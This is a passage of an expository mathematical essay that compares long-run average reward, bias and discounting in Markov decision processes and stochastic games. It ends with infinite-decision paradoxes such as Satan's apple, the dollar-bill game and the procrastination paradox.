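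If the agent takes one step per second, its average reward peaks after about 17 years and does not peak again until about 68 years after the start. For the first 17 years between those peaks, the agent receives no reward. A designer who prefers this agent to the steady one has to accept that each period without reward will be longer than the last.

For costs the two limits swap roles, because a high average cost is bad. Li uses the lower limit for rewards and the Indian Institute of Science lecture uses the upper limit for costs, so both use the cautious limit.

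An agent with two goals can score especially well when its average rewards are judged by their upper limits. Velner, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012), in *The Complexity of Multi-Mean-Payoff and Multi-Energy Games*, consider an agent that moves between two places. Each step spent staying in the first place gives a reward of 2 towards one goal, each step spent staying in the second gives 2 towards the other, and moving gives nothing. If the ratio of each stay's length to the total time before it grows without bound, both running averages have an upper limit of 2, the maximum for either goal, although the two averages never add up to more than 2 at any one time. By lower limits, the best the agent can do for both goals together is 1 each, for example by staying n steps in each place and slowly increasing n.

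An agent with finite memory can't quite do even that, because it ends up in a cycle. If the cycle includes both places, the agent spends a fixed share of its time moving between them.

When rewards depend on chance, the designer must also choose whether to take the limit in each run and then average over runs, or to average over runs first. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent follows the doubling blocks or their mirror image, with every 1 and 0 exchanged. The expected reward is ½ at every step, so the average of the expected rewards converges to ½. But in each run the average reward swings between values near 1/3 and 2/3, so the expected lower limit is 1/3 and the expected upper limit is 2/3.

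Researchers use several of these versions. *Partially Known MDPs* (Pérez, 2021) uses the expected lower limit. Grand-Clément and colleagues use the expected upper limit, and point out that all the versions agree for stationary policies when there are finitely many states.

### Why finitely many states are enough

In many problems the best policy's average reward converges, so the disagreement matters less than the examples suggest. A Markov decision process is a problem in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. With finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy has a long-run average, as we saw for Markov chains, and at least one stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Xia, Guo and Cao (2020), in *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes*, note that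 the agent gains nothing from remembering its history or choosing at random.

We can see why when each action has only one possible result. Suppose there are N states and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Any path of n steps splits into loops that don't repeat a state before they close, plus fewer than N leftover steps. Let g be the average reward on the best loop that the agent can reach. The loops in its path then average at most g, and the leftover steps add less than N to the total. The running average is therefore at most g + N/n, so even its upper limit can't exceed g. A stationary policy that goes to the best loop and stays on it achieves g.

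If the lamp gives a reward of 1 whenever it is on, the best loop has a single step, which leaves the lamp on. Its average reward is 1, higher than the doubling agent's under either limit. A designer looking for the best policy in a finite problem of this kind therefore doesn't have to choose between the limits. The choice still matters when comparing suboptimal policies or when the agent has several goals, as in the example with two places.

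### What infinitely many states change

Neither the theorem nor the argument about loops covers an agent that can keep reaching new states. Xia and colleagues discuss an example from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes. The states are 1, 2, 3, …, and the agent starts in state 1. In state i it can stay, which gives a reward of 1 − 1/i, or move to state i + 1, which gives a reward of 0.

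Under a stationary policy that doesn't randomise, an agent that stays once in state i stays there forever, and its long-run average reward is 1 − 1/i. An agent that never stays earns 0. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by staying in a state with a large enough i, but no such policy reaches 1.

An agent that remembers how long it has been in a state can. It stays i times in state i and then moves on, which gives the rewards

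0, 0, ½, ½, 0, ⅔, ⅔, ⅔, 0, …

When the agent leaves state i, it has taken i(i + 3)/2 steps and earned a total reward of i(i − 1)/2, so its running average is (i − 1)/(i + 3). This is about 0.69 when it leaves state 10 and 0.96 when it leaves state 100, and tends to 1 as i grows. The agent still loses reward on each move, but moves make up a smaller and smaller share of its steps.

The Indian Institute of Science lecture extends the negative result to every stationary policy, but the result fails for at least one that randomises. An agent that stays in state i with probability i/(i + 1) makes i stays there on average, and with probability 1 its long-run average reward is 1. This agent looks only at its current state. Randomness can replace memory in some other problems too. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*, study agents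 that maximise the expected upper limit of the single rewards, not of their running average. They prove that if an optimal policy exists, there is one that randomises without memory. Sudderth had shown in 2020 that there is also one that doesn't randomise but counts the steps.

In another of the lecture's examples, no amount of randomness is enough. An agent makes round trips from a base, earning nothing on the way out and 2 per step on the way back. Whenever it turns round, it risks getting stuck forever and earning nothing more. At distance i from the base, the probability of getting stuck is 1/(4i²), so the risk is smaller further out.

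An agent that always turns at distance 10 succeeds 399 times out of 400, but over endless trips it is certain to get stuck eventually, so its long-run average is 0. Every stationary policy has the same problem, including those that choose the distance at random, because the risk per trip never falls. An agent that goes one step further on every trip can escape. The probability that it never gets stuck is

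(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/16)(1 − 1/36) … = 2/π

or about 0.64. If it never gets stuck, its average tends to 1, so its expected long-run average is also 2/π. With a longest possible distance, the risk would have a minimum above zero and memory would no longer help, in line with the theorem for finitely many states.

Sometimes no policy is optimal, even if policies can use memory and randomness. Suppose the agent in Puterman's example can never leave a state once it has chosen to stay there. It can still secure 1 − 1/i for any i, but it earns nothing unless it stays somewhere, and wherever it stays, it would have earned more by going further.

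### Indifference to any finite stretch

Even when the long-run average exists and some policy maximises it, the average does not depend on the rewards in any finite stretch of the run. If we change m of the rewards by at most c each, the average over n steps changes by at most mc/n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

Suppose one agent loses 1,000 at each of its first million steps and then earns 1 at every step, while another earns 1 at every step from the start. Both have a long-run average of 1, even though the first agent would have a net loss if it were stopped at any point in its first billion steps. The two would still tie if the losses lasted a trillion steps, or any other finite number.

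*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) concludes that policies chosen for their gain alone are "arguably not highly suitable in practice". Yu and Heidt see the same weakness in their own basic learning algorithm. The algorithm eventually finds policies with the best possible gain, but these can perform poorly before they reach their long-run behaviour.

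Long-run average reward ignores the rewards in any finite stretch, but it does penalise some mistakes made there that the agent can never undo. Yu and Heidt give the example of an agent that goes down a steep slope and can't climb back, so one step can lower the best gain it can still achieve. In an environment where the agent can always get back to where it was, no finite series of mistakes lowers that gain.

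### Breaking ties by bias

The usual remedy is to compare policies with the same gain by their bias, which is the expected total of the differences between the rewards and the gain:

h(s) = expected value of (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + …

The two learners from the discussion of overtaking, which needed 10 and 100 steps to learn a task, both have a gain of 1, but their biases are −10 and −100. The difference of 90 is the faster learner's permanent lead in total reward. The agent that loses 1,000 on each of its first million steps has a bias of about −1 billion.

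For the toggling agent, the sum doesn't converge. If the agent starts in On, the differences are ½, −½, ½, −½, …, and their running totals alternate between ½ and 0. Li therefore defines the bias as the limit of the running average of these totals, which is ¼. If the agent starts in Off, the bias is −¼. So starting in On is worth ½ more in total reward, close to the expected lead of 0.505 that we found for a switch that sometimes sticks.

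A policy is bias-optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) cites the standard result that, with finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy that doesn't randomise is bias-optimal. In *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe a learning algorithm that optimises the gain and then the bias. Yu and Heidt extended their basic algorithm to aim for a nearly optimal bias, which consistently improved the agents' early performance in their experiments.

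But bias only breaks exact ties in gain. Suppose one policy earns 0.9 at every step, and another earns nothing for a million steps and 0.901 per step from then on. The second has the higher gain, so it ranks first regardless of bias, even though its total reward takes 901 million steps to catch up. A designer who would rather have the first policy needs an objective that weighs early rewards against later ones.

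Some agents also tie on both gain and bias. A single reward of 1 gives a gain of 0 and a bias of 1 whether it arrives at the first step or the millionth, so an agent that gets it sooner scores no higher on either.

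## Discounting and what happens as it is removed

Unlike gain and bias, discounting always makes a positive reward worth more if it arrives sooner. A designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies each reward by γ once for every step of delay. The value of a run is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

which is also the expected total reward of an agent that stops with probability 1 − γ after each step.

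### A total that always exists

If no reward exceeds c in size, the terms after the first n add up to at most cγⁿ/(1 − γ) in size, and this bound shrinks to 0 as n grows. The running totals therefore converge for any bounded rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a total of 10 instead of infinity. Thomson's series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … becomes 1 − γ + γ² − γ³ + …, which adds up to 1/(1 + γ), or about 0.526 for the same γ.

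Multiplying the total by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. The result is then a weighted average of the rewards, which we can compare with the running average. From here on, "discounted value" means this normalised version.

Discounting guarantees a finite total but gives distant rewards very little weight. A common rule of thumb puts the effective horizon, the stretch of future that matters, at 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.99, that is 100 steps, and the first 100 steps carry 63% of the total weight. Hutter instead counts the steps needed to reach half the weight, which gives 69. A reward 1,000 steps away has less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one.

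For any effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. Hutter remarks that looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. An agent learning which of several slot machines pays best can also get stuck on an inferior one, however close γ is to 1, because exploring further gives up reward now for gains that come too late. The earlier policy, which earns nothing for a million steps and then 0.901 per step, beats a steady 0.9 only if the effective horizon is longer than about 900 million steps.

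Discounting by a constant factor also has the advantage that the plan that was best at the start is still best at later steps. When the agent reaches a later step, the weights of all the remaining rewards have grown in the same proportion.

### Fixing γ and moving the start

We can now take two limits. In the first, we keep γ fixed and calculate the value of the rest of the run from later and later steps. In the second, we calculate the value of the run from its first step and let γ approach 1.

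As we saw at the start, the toggling agent has no limit of the first kind. If the next reward is 1, the discounted value is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 + γ)

and if the next reward is 0, it is γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.9 these are 10/19 and 9/19, or about 0.526 and 0.474.

Longer blocks make the discounted value swing more. Suppose the rewards are one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on. The running average converges to 1/2, but the blocks eventually become much longer than the effective horizon. The discounted value is then close to 1 at the start of a long block of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a long block of 0s.

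Hutter considers more general discounting, in which the steps can have any positive weights that never increase and have a finite sum. The value at step k is the weighted average of the rewards from step k onward. The main theorem is that, for every bounded sequence of rewards, if this value and the running average of the rewards both converge as k grows, their limits are equal.

Whether one limit exists when the other does depends on how fast the effective horizon grows as the run goes on.

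| Weight of step k | Effective horizon at step k | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| γᵏ | Constant | If the discounted value converges, so does the running average |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k steps | Either both converge or neither does |
| 1/(k ln² k) | About k² steps | If the running average converges, so does the discounted value |

The boundary is a horizon that grows in proportion to k. The running average of a sequence of 0s and 1s can settle between 0 and 1 only if the blocks eventually become short compared with the number of steps before them. A horizon of about k steps at step k then covers many blocks, so the discounted value averages over them and also settles. A constant horizon may cover only part of one block, so the discounted value may not settle.

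With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), the total weight from step k onward is exactly 1/k. The total from step 2k onward is half that, so half the weight lies in the next k steps. The toggling agent's value at step k is then within about 1/(4k) of 1/2, so it converges to 1/2 as k grows. The agent has to know its own age to use these weights, but Hutter recommends them because nobody has to choose a timescale in advance. He suggests that people do something similar, since someone aged k rarely plans more than about k years ahead.

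The discounted value can converge even when the average does not. If the horizon at step k is about k² steps, it covers more and more of the doubling blocks as k grows, and their discounted value converges to 1/2.

The condition that weights never increase is essential. If a designer weighted only the toggling agent's even steps, the agent's discounted value would always be 0, although its running average tends to 1/2.

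### Fixing the start and letting γ approach 1

The toggling agent that starts in On has a discounted score of 1/(1 + γ), measured from its first step. This is 0.526 for γ = 0.9, 0.5025 for γ = 0.99 and 0.50025 for γ = 0.999. As γ approaches 1, the score approaches 1/2, which is also the agent's long-run average reward. The limit is the same if the agent starts in Off.

This agreement is general. If Aₙ is the average of the first n rewards, the discounted value equals

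(1 − γ)² × (A₁ + 2γA₂ + 3γ²A₃ + 4γ³A₄ + …)

The weights on the running averages add up to 1, and the largest are at lengths close to the effective horizon. As γ approaches 1, the weight on any fixed number of early averages tends to 0. So if the running average converges, the discounted value converges to the same limit, as Georg Frobenius proved in 1880. If the running average doesn't converge, the discounted value can't end up outside the range between the average's lower and upper limits.

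The converse is harder to prove and doesn't hold for all sequences. The rewards 1, −2, 3, −4, … have a discounted value that tends to 0 as γ approaches 1, while their running average keeps alternating between values near 1/2 and −1/2. In 1914 G. H. Hardy and Littlewood, who wrote the jar puzzle, proved that if rewards are bounded and their discounted value converges as γ approaches 1, their running average also converges.

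The doubling blocks are a good test. Their running average never settles, so by Hardy and Littlewood's theorem their discounted value can't converge either. A block of 1s that begins at step m ends at step 2m − 1 and contributes (γᵐ − γ²ᵐ)/γ, so the discounted value is G(γ)/γ, where

G(γ) = γ − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁸ + γ¹⁶ − …

We can also check directly that G(γ) has no limit as γ approaches 1. Since G(γ) + G(γ²) = γ, the only possible limit is 1/2. But G(γ) = γ − γ² + G(γ⁴), so G is larger at γ than at γ⁴. At γ = 0.99864, G is about 0.5023. Repeatedly taking fourth roots from there brings γ as close to 1 as we like and increases G each time, so G can't tend to 1/2.

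The swings are tiny, though. With an effective horizon of 733 steps the discounted value is about 0.503, with 1,467 steps it is about 0.497, and with 2,933 steps it is back at 0.503. Each further doubling moves it to the other side of 1/2, and the range settles at 1/2 ± 0.00275. For smaller γ the value can lie outside this range; it is 0.520 for γ = 0.9. The swings are small because the discounted value blends running averages over a wide range of lengths, some near their peaks and some near their troughs. A designer who tried a few discount factors close to 1 and rounded to two decimal places would see 0.50 every time and might conclude that the value had converged.

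| Rewards | Running average | Discounted value, γ = 0.9, later and later starts | Discounted value from step 1, γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | Tends to 1/2 | Alternates between 0.526 and 0.474 | Tends to 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | Tends to 1/2 | Swings between values near 0 and 1 | Tends to 1/2 |
| Blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | Swings between values near 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between values near 0 and 1 | Swings between about 0.497 and 0.503 |

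### One policy for every γ near 1

So far the run has been fixed, but changing γ may also change which policy is best. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every γ between some threshold and 1. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

The proof, which Renault (2019) gives in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, uses the fact that there are only finitely many stationary policies that don't randomise. For any γ, one of them is best. Under a given policy, the value of each state is 1 − γ times the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving these equations expresses each value as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either always equal or equal for only finitely many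 γ. So above some γ less than 1, no two policies change places, and whichever policy is best stays best as γ approaches 1.

This threshold can be very close to 1. In the choice between a steady 0.9 and a delayed 0.901, it corresponds to the effective horizon of about 900 million steps, and the delayed option is Blackwell optimal. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the highest gain, so, like the long-run average, Blackwell optimality can still favour a long delay for a slightly higher average reward. But it does break the ties that gain and bias leave between earlier and later rewards. Grand-Clément and colleagues give medical treatment as a case in which both timescales matter, because doctors care whether a patient survives to leave hospital and also care about the patient's condition in the meantime.

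Blackwell's theorem has no equivalent for finite horizons. In one of Renault's examples, the Blackwell-optimal policy behaves like the toggling agent, alternating between two states and scoring 1/(1 + γ). If the problem ends after a known number of steps, the best plan is to alternate until three or four steps before the end and then leave the cycle, which earns one extra reward. When to leave depends on the length of the problem, so no single policy is best for all long finite horizons.

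### Games between two players

The proof of Blackwell's theorem doesn't carry over to an agent with an opponent. In a zero-sum stochastic game, two players choose actions at every step, their actions affect the reward and the next state, and the second player loses whatever the first one gains. The game's value is the expected reward the first player can guarantee whatever the second player does.

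We can picture one of Renault's examples as a runner facing an opponent with a single snowball. At each step the runner hides or runs, and the opponent holds the snowball or throws it. If the runner hides and the opponent holds, the runner earns 0 and they play again. If the runner runs while the opponent throws, the snowball hits and the runner earns 0 forever. In the other two cases the runner is safe and earns 1 forever.

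The discounted value of this game is 1/(1 + √(1 − γ)), which is 0.909 for γ = 0.99 and 0.990 for γ = 0.9999, and tends to 1 as γ approaches 1. The runner's best strategy is to run with a probability of 9.1% per step for γ = 0.99 and 1.0% for γ = 0.9999. The best probability is different for every γ, so no strategy is Blackwell optimal. In the limit the runner never runs, and an opponent who keeps holding the snowball limits the runner's payoff to 0.

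The value still has a limit. Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that it always does when there are finitely many states and actions and both players see the state. For γ close to 1, the value is a power series in some root of 1 − γ (the square root in this case), and such a series can't keep oscillating as γ approaches 1. The value of the game with n steps converges to the same limit as n grows.

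Players may also want a strategy that works when they don't know γ or n. In 1981 Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that every finite game of this kind has strategies that are nearly optimal for all long enough horizons and all γ close enough to 1. Their strategy uses an imaginary discount factor that rises after high rewards, making the player more patient, and falls after low ones.

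A game called the Big Match shows why such adjustments are necessary. At each step the second player chooses left or right, and the first player continues or stops. As long as the first player continues, right gives a reward of 1 and left gives 0. Stopping fixes the reward forever, at 1 if the second player chose left at that step and at 0 if the second player chose right. The value is 1/2 for every γ and every n. For a given γ, the first player can guarantee this value by stopping with a small fixed probability at each step. But if the second player always chooses right, the first player will eventually stop and fix the reward at 0, so the same strategy guarantees a long-run average of only 0.

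David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found a better strategy in 1968. If the opponent has chosen right m more times than left, the first player stops with probability 1/(m + M + 1)², where M is a constant. In the proof that Renault gives, the expected average reward over the first T steps is at least

M/(2(M + 1)) − M/(2T)

against any opponent. With M = 9, that is 0.45 − 4.5/T. An opponent who often chooses right has been paying the first player well, so there is little reason to stop, while an opponent who often chooses left makes stopping attractive.

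### Games whose values never settle

A game with finitely many states can lack a limit value if the players have a continuous range of actions. *A Zero-Sum Stochastic Game with Compact Action Sets and no Asymptotic Value* (Vigeral, 2013) constructs a four-state game in which neither the discounted value nor the n-step value converges. The probabilities of moving between states vary continuously with the players' actions but oscillate infinitely often. In an extreme case, the first player can guarantee an average of 1 if the game lasts 100 or 10,000 steps, and the second can hold that player to −1 if it lasts 1,000 or 100,000. Vigeral explains that it had been plausible to expect limit values in larger classes of games because a long game can be rescaled to last one unit of time, with the players moving at ever shorter intervals, and its value should then approach that of a game in continuous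 time.

Renault describes a simpler game with the same defect. It has one state with payoff 0 and another with payoff 1. In the state with payoff 0, the first player chooses a number α. At each step the game moves to the state with payoff 1 with probability α, and gets stuck at 0 forever with probability α². A larger α means a shorter wait but a greater risk of getting stuck. In the state with payoff 1, the second player makes the same kind of choice, trying to move the game back to the state with payoff 0 at the risk of getting stuck at 1 forever.

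For γ close to 1, the best compromise for both players is a number close to √(1 − γ). The second player can choose any number up to 1/2, but the first player can choose only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. If the effective horizon grows through 256, 4,096, 65,536 and so on, that number is always available to the first player, and the game's value tends to 1/2. If it grows through 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and so on, the first player has to choose half or double that number, and the value tends to 4/9. The value therefore has no limit as γ approaches 1.

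The same effect can occur when the players have finitely many actions. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, produced it with seven states and two actions per player by hiding part of the state. The players see the rewards and each other's actions, but they can only infer how risky it would be to leave their current situation. Waiting for favourable signals reduces the risk, and it takes about 2ⁿ steps on average to bring it down to 1/2ⁿ. The first player can achieve a risk of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, but the second is limited to 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. The value tends to 1/2 along one sequence of discount factors and to 5/9 along another. The game has finitely many states, but the players' strategies depend on their beliefs about the state, which can take infinitely many values. The example refuted a conjecture by Mertens that all finite zero-sum games have a limit value, even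 when players have incomplete information.

Most single-agent problems have fewer of these difficulties. Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin proved in 1992 that, for one player, the best discounted values converge uniformly across all starting states exactly when the best n-step values do, and that the limits are the same. Their result holds even with infinitely many states, and it extends Hardy and Littlewood's result from a single run to the best an agent can do.

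### When the probabilities are uncertain

An opponent can also represent a designer's ignorance. A designer who doesn't know the exact probabilities of moving between states can specify a set of plausible ones and judge each policy by its worst case over that set. This model, called a robust Markov decision process, amounts to a game against an opponent who picks the probabilities.

Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with no worst case. An agent starts in a state that pays 0, and an adversary sets the probability α that it leaves at each step. On leaving, it gets stuck in a state that pays −1 with probability 1 − α, and otherwise in one that pays 0. For any α above 0, the agent eventually leaves, so its expected long-run average is −(1 − α). The adversary can bring this as close to −1 as it likes by making α smaller, but can't reach −1, because at α = 0 the agent never leaves and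 its average is 0. Under discounting there is a worst α, which is about 9% for γ = 0.99. As γ approaches 1, the worst discounted value tends to −1 and the α that produces it tends to 0, even though the average at α = 0 is 0.

With a second action, there may be no Blackwell optimal policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues give each action its own set of plausible probabilities and make the boundaries of the two sets cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. As γ approaches 1, the worst cases move along these boundaries, and which action is better keeps changing.

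The damage is limited, because the value lost by using the wrong action tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. If the adversary can choose the probabilities separately for each state and action, the best worst-case value always has a limit. In that case, for any chosen margin, a single stationary policy also comes within that margin of the best for all γ close enough to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues restore full Blackwell optimality by requiring that the adversary's sets of probabilities can be described with polynomials and exponentials, which excludes edges that cross infinitely often. Nearly all the sets that people use in practice qualify, such as the set of all probabilities within a given distance of an estimate.

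The result is weaker if the adversary must choose one set of probabilities for all the actions in a state, without knowing which action the agent will take. The best policy may then have to randomise in proportions that change with γ, as the runner's does, and Blackwell optimality can fail even for sets with straight edges.

Wang and Atia (2026), in *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study problems in which the long-run average depends on where the agent starts. They prove that if the adversary chooses separately for each state and action, from closed and bounded sets, then for each starting state the best discounted and n-step values converge to the same limit. One stationary policy achieves these limits for all starting states. A limit value therefore exists under these conditions even when edges that cross infinitely often prevent Blackwell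 optimality.

In ordinary finite problems, gain and bias together solve a pair of equations that can be used to check that a policy is optimal. Wang and Atia show that a robust problem may have no such solution with a finite bias. In the example with the adversary, the limit value is −1, but when α is small the agent can first earn 0 for about 1/α steps. This temporary advantage over the long-run rate grows without bound as α approaches 0, so no finite bias can represent it.

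## When better and better plans converge to a bad one

In the snowball game, the runner's best strategies approach a strategy of never running, which guarantees nothing. An agent with no opponent can have the same problem, even when every run has a definite value. Hutter gives the example of an agent whose only reward comes when it first acts, and is (k − 1)/k if that happens at step k. With a horizon of 10 steps, its best plan is to wait until step 10 and earn 0.9, and with a horizon of 100, it is to wait until step 100 and earn 0.99. As the horizon grows, these plans approach the plan of never acting, which earns 0.

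### Discontinuity at infinity

A sequence of plans converges to a limit plan if, for any number n, all plans from some point in the sequence onward agree with the limit plan for at least the first n steps. For example, the plan to act at step 100 and the plan never to act agree for the first 99 steps. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek, 2014) describes a problem called discontinuity at infinity. Plausible principles seem to support every choice in a sequence, but the sequence converges to a choice whose utility (a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent) is much lower than the limit of the earlier utilities. For Hutter's lazy agent, the utilities approach 1, but the limit plan has a utility of 0.

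With a fixed discount factor, the agent does act. Acting at step k is worth γᵏ⁻¹(k − 1)/k, and waiting one more step increases this only if k is less than 1/√(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, and for γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 do. As γ approaches 1, the best step goes to infinity, and the best policies again approach the policy of never acting. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out because the problem has infinitely many states, since the reward depends on the step number.

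A short horizon can have the same effect if it moves with the agent. Suppose the agent always considers only the current step and the next one. At step k it can earn (k − 1)/k by acting now or k/(k + 1) by acting at the next step, so it waits, planning to act then. At the next step it faces the same kind of choice and waits again, so it never acts.

### Working for a holiday that never comes

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) had earlier described an agent that can take l days of holiday after √l consecutive days of work. It earns 1 per day of holiday and nothing for work. An agent that lives for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100. One that lives for 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work first. In the limit it works forever and earns nothing, which is the worst possible result.

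This agent has much better endless plans. If it repeatedly works for 2 days and rests for 4, its long-run average reward is 2/3. If it works for 1 day and rests for 1, then works for 2 and rests for 4, then works for 3 and rests for 9, and so on, its average tends to 1, the highest possible. The long-run average therefore ranks endless plans sensibly here, and the mistake is building an endless plan from the best finite ones. The lazy agent is worse off because it has no best endless plan. Whenever it acts, it would have earned more by acting later.

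Hutter wanted to give an agent an infinite horizon. The best action at a given step may keep changing as the horizon grows, so it may have no limit. He therefore considered the set of actions that are best for at least one horizon of m steps or more. As m grows, this set can lose members but never becomes empty, so if there are finitely many actions, at least one stays in the set however large m gets. Hutter's rule lets the agent take any of the actions that stay, so it always has one to take, even if the values of the plans don't converge.

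But the action may be bad. In the holiday example, working is the best action for every long enough horizon, however long the agent has already worked. It is therefore the only action in the limit set, and the agent never rests. Choosing a huge finite horizon doesn't help much. Hutter mentions 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ as a possible choice, but with that horizon the agent would work for about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ days before its first holiday. He wasn't sure whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a marginal or a central issue.

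Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell a similar story about Donald Trump in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell, and he accepts. The next evening God offers two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts again. After n days he is owed 2n days in Heaven, but he accepts every offer and so spends eternity in Hell.

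*Gambling with the devil* (Bertram, 2003) passes on a puzzle in which someone in hell may gamble once for their freedom. If they gamble today, the devil will toss one coin, and they go free if it lands heads. If they wait until tomorrow, the devil will toss two, and a single head will be enough. If the offer keeps improving in this way, the chance of freedom goes from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on. Another day of torment seems worth enduring for a better chance of avoiding an eternity of it, but anyone who always reasons like this never gambles and so never leaves.

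### Satan's apple

Arntzenius and colleagues think Donald's mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. They devised another puzzle, Satan's apple, in which the agent doesn't make this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and gives leaving Eden a value of −10. Taking the first n pieces is then worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.999 for ten pieces, while taking all of them is worth 1 − 10 = −9.

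Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, she can take piece 1 as well and still stay in Eden. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she will have to leave whether or not she takes piece 1. Either way, she gains 1/2 by taking it. The same argument applies to every other piece, so Eve takes them all and has to leave Eden.

If Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, Satan's argument is invalid. Arntzenius and colleagues explain its appeal by comparing it with choosing an outfit for a party. Suppose a pair of green trousers looks better than any other pair, whatever else you wear. If you have finitely many outfits, one must be the best, and it must include the green trousers, since otherwise changing trousers would improve it. Eve has infinitely many options and none of them is best, so this proof doesn't apply to her. She can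 take some large finite number of pieces.

Choosing one piece at a time is harder. Suppose Satan offers the pieces at intervals that halve each time, and Eve is sure that her decision about one piece won't influence her later decisions. She is better off taking each piece, whatever she expects to do later. Resolving to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because she will then have just as good a reason to take the next one.

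Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve is then rationally required to lose Eden. To make this easier to believe, they hand her decisions to infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, one for each piece. Adviser 37 wants the best for Eve but can't affect what the others decide. Whatever they decide, she does better with piece 37 than without it.

Bartha and colleagues compare Eve's situation to having circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A standard argument against such preferences is that they expose an agent to a money pump, a series of attractive trades that leaves the agent where it started, but poorer. Eve can be pumped too. Suppose she buys every piece from Satan, each for half its value. He then offers to take back the apple and let her stay in Eden for a further payment of 5. She accepts, since the alternative is worse, and ends up where she began,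 having paid 5.5. Yet nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if no solution to such cases works, money-pump arguments are invalid.

### The dollar-bill game

In another puzzle, a player who makes the most profitable choice at every step ends up with nothing. Barrett and Arntzenius (1999), in *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, imagine an endless stack of dollar bills with serial numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on. At the nth offer, the player can take one bill, or take 2ⁿ⁺¹ bills and then give back the lowest-numbered bill they hold. The first option always gains $1, while the second gains $3 at the first offer and $7 at the second offer.

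*A Short Note on the Infinite Decision Puzzle* (García Fronti, 2008) presents a simpler version, in which the greedy option is always to take three bills and give one back.

| Offer | Bills taken | Bill given back | Bills held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 4 to 6 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 | 3 | 4 to 9 |
| n | 3n − 2 to 3n | n | n + 1 to 3n |

After n offers, a greedy player has 2n bills and a modest one has n, so greed is the best plan for any finite number of offers. If the bank makes infinitely many offers in a finite time, though, the greedy player gives back every bill and ends up with none, as in the Ross–Littlewood jar, while the modest player ends up with all of them. But if the offers come at a steady pace, the greedy player is always ahead and never runs out of money.

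Mark Machina objected that the state after all the offers isn't well defined, and Myron Pulier objected that the infinite sum isn't. García Fronti thinks Benacerraf's work on supertasks answers both, but by Benacerraf's reasoning the offers alone don't determine what the player has at the end. García Fronti also reports a better reply from Barrett and Arntzenius's *Why the Infinite Decision Puzzle is Puzzling* (2002), which tracks each bill instead of adding up the player's wealth. The greedy player then ends up with no bills, by the same continuity principle that implies the jar is empty.

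Barrett and Arntzenius also showed that the puzzle doesn't require infinite wealth. If each extra bill is worth less than the one before, so that holding j bills has a utility of 1 − 1/2ʲ, the greedy player's utility rises towards 1 before dropping to 0. They accept that the puzzle needs an infinite series of decisions.

### The procrastination paradox

Suppose an endless series of agents, one for each step, can each press a button or leave it alone. An agent's utility is 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it.

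An agent can reason that its successor will either press the button or have a proof that some later agent will. If it trusts its successor's proofs, it can conclude that a later agent will press the button. It then leaves the button alone, as its rule requires. Every other agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button and they all get 0.

This too is a discontinuity at infinity. For every k, the plan in which agent k presses the button is worth 1 to the first agent. As k grows, these plans converge to a plan in which nobody presses it, and that plan is worth 0.

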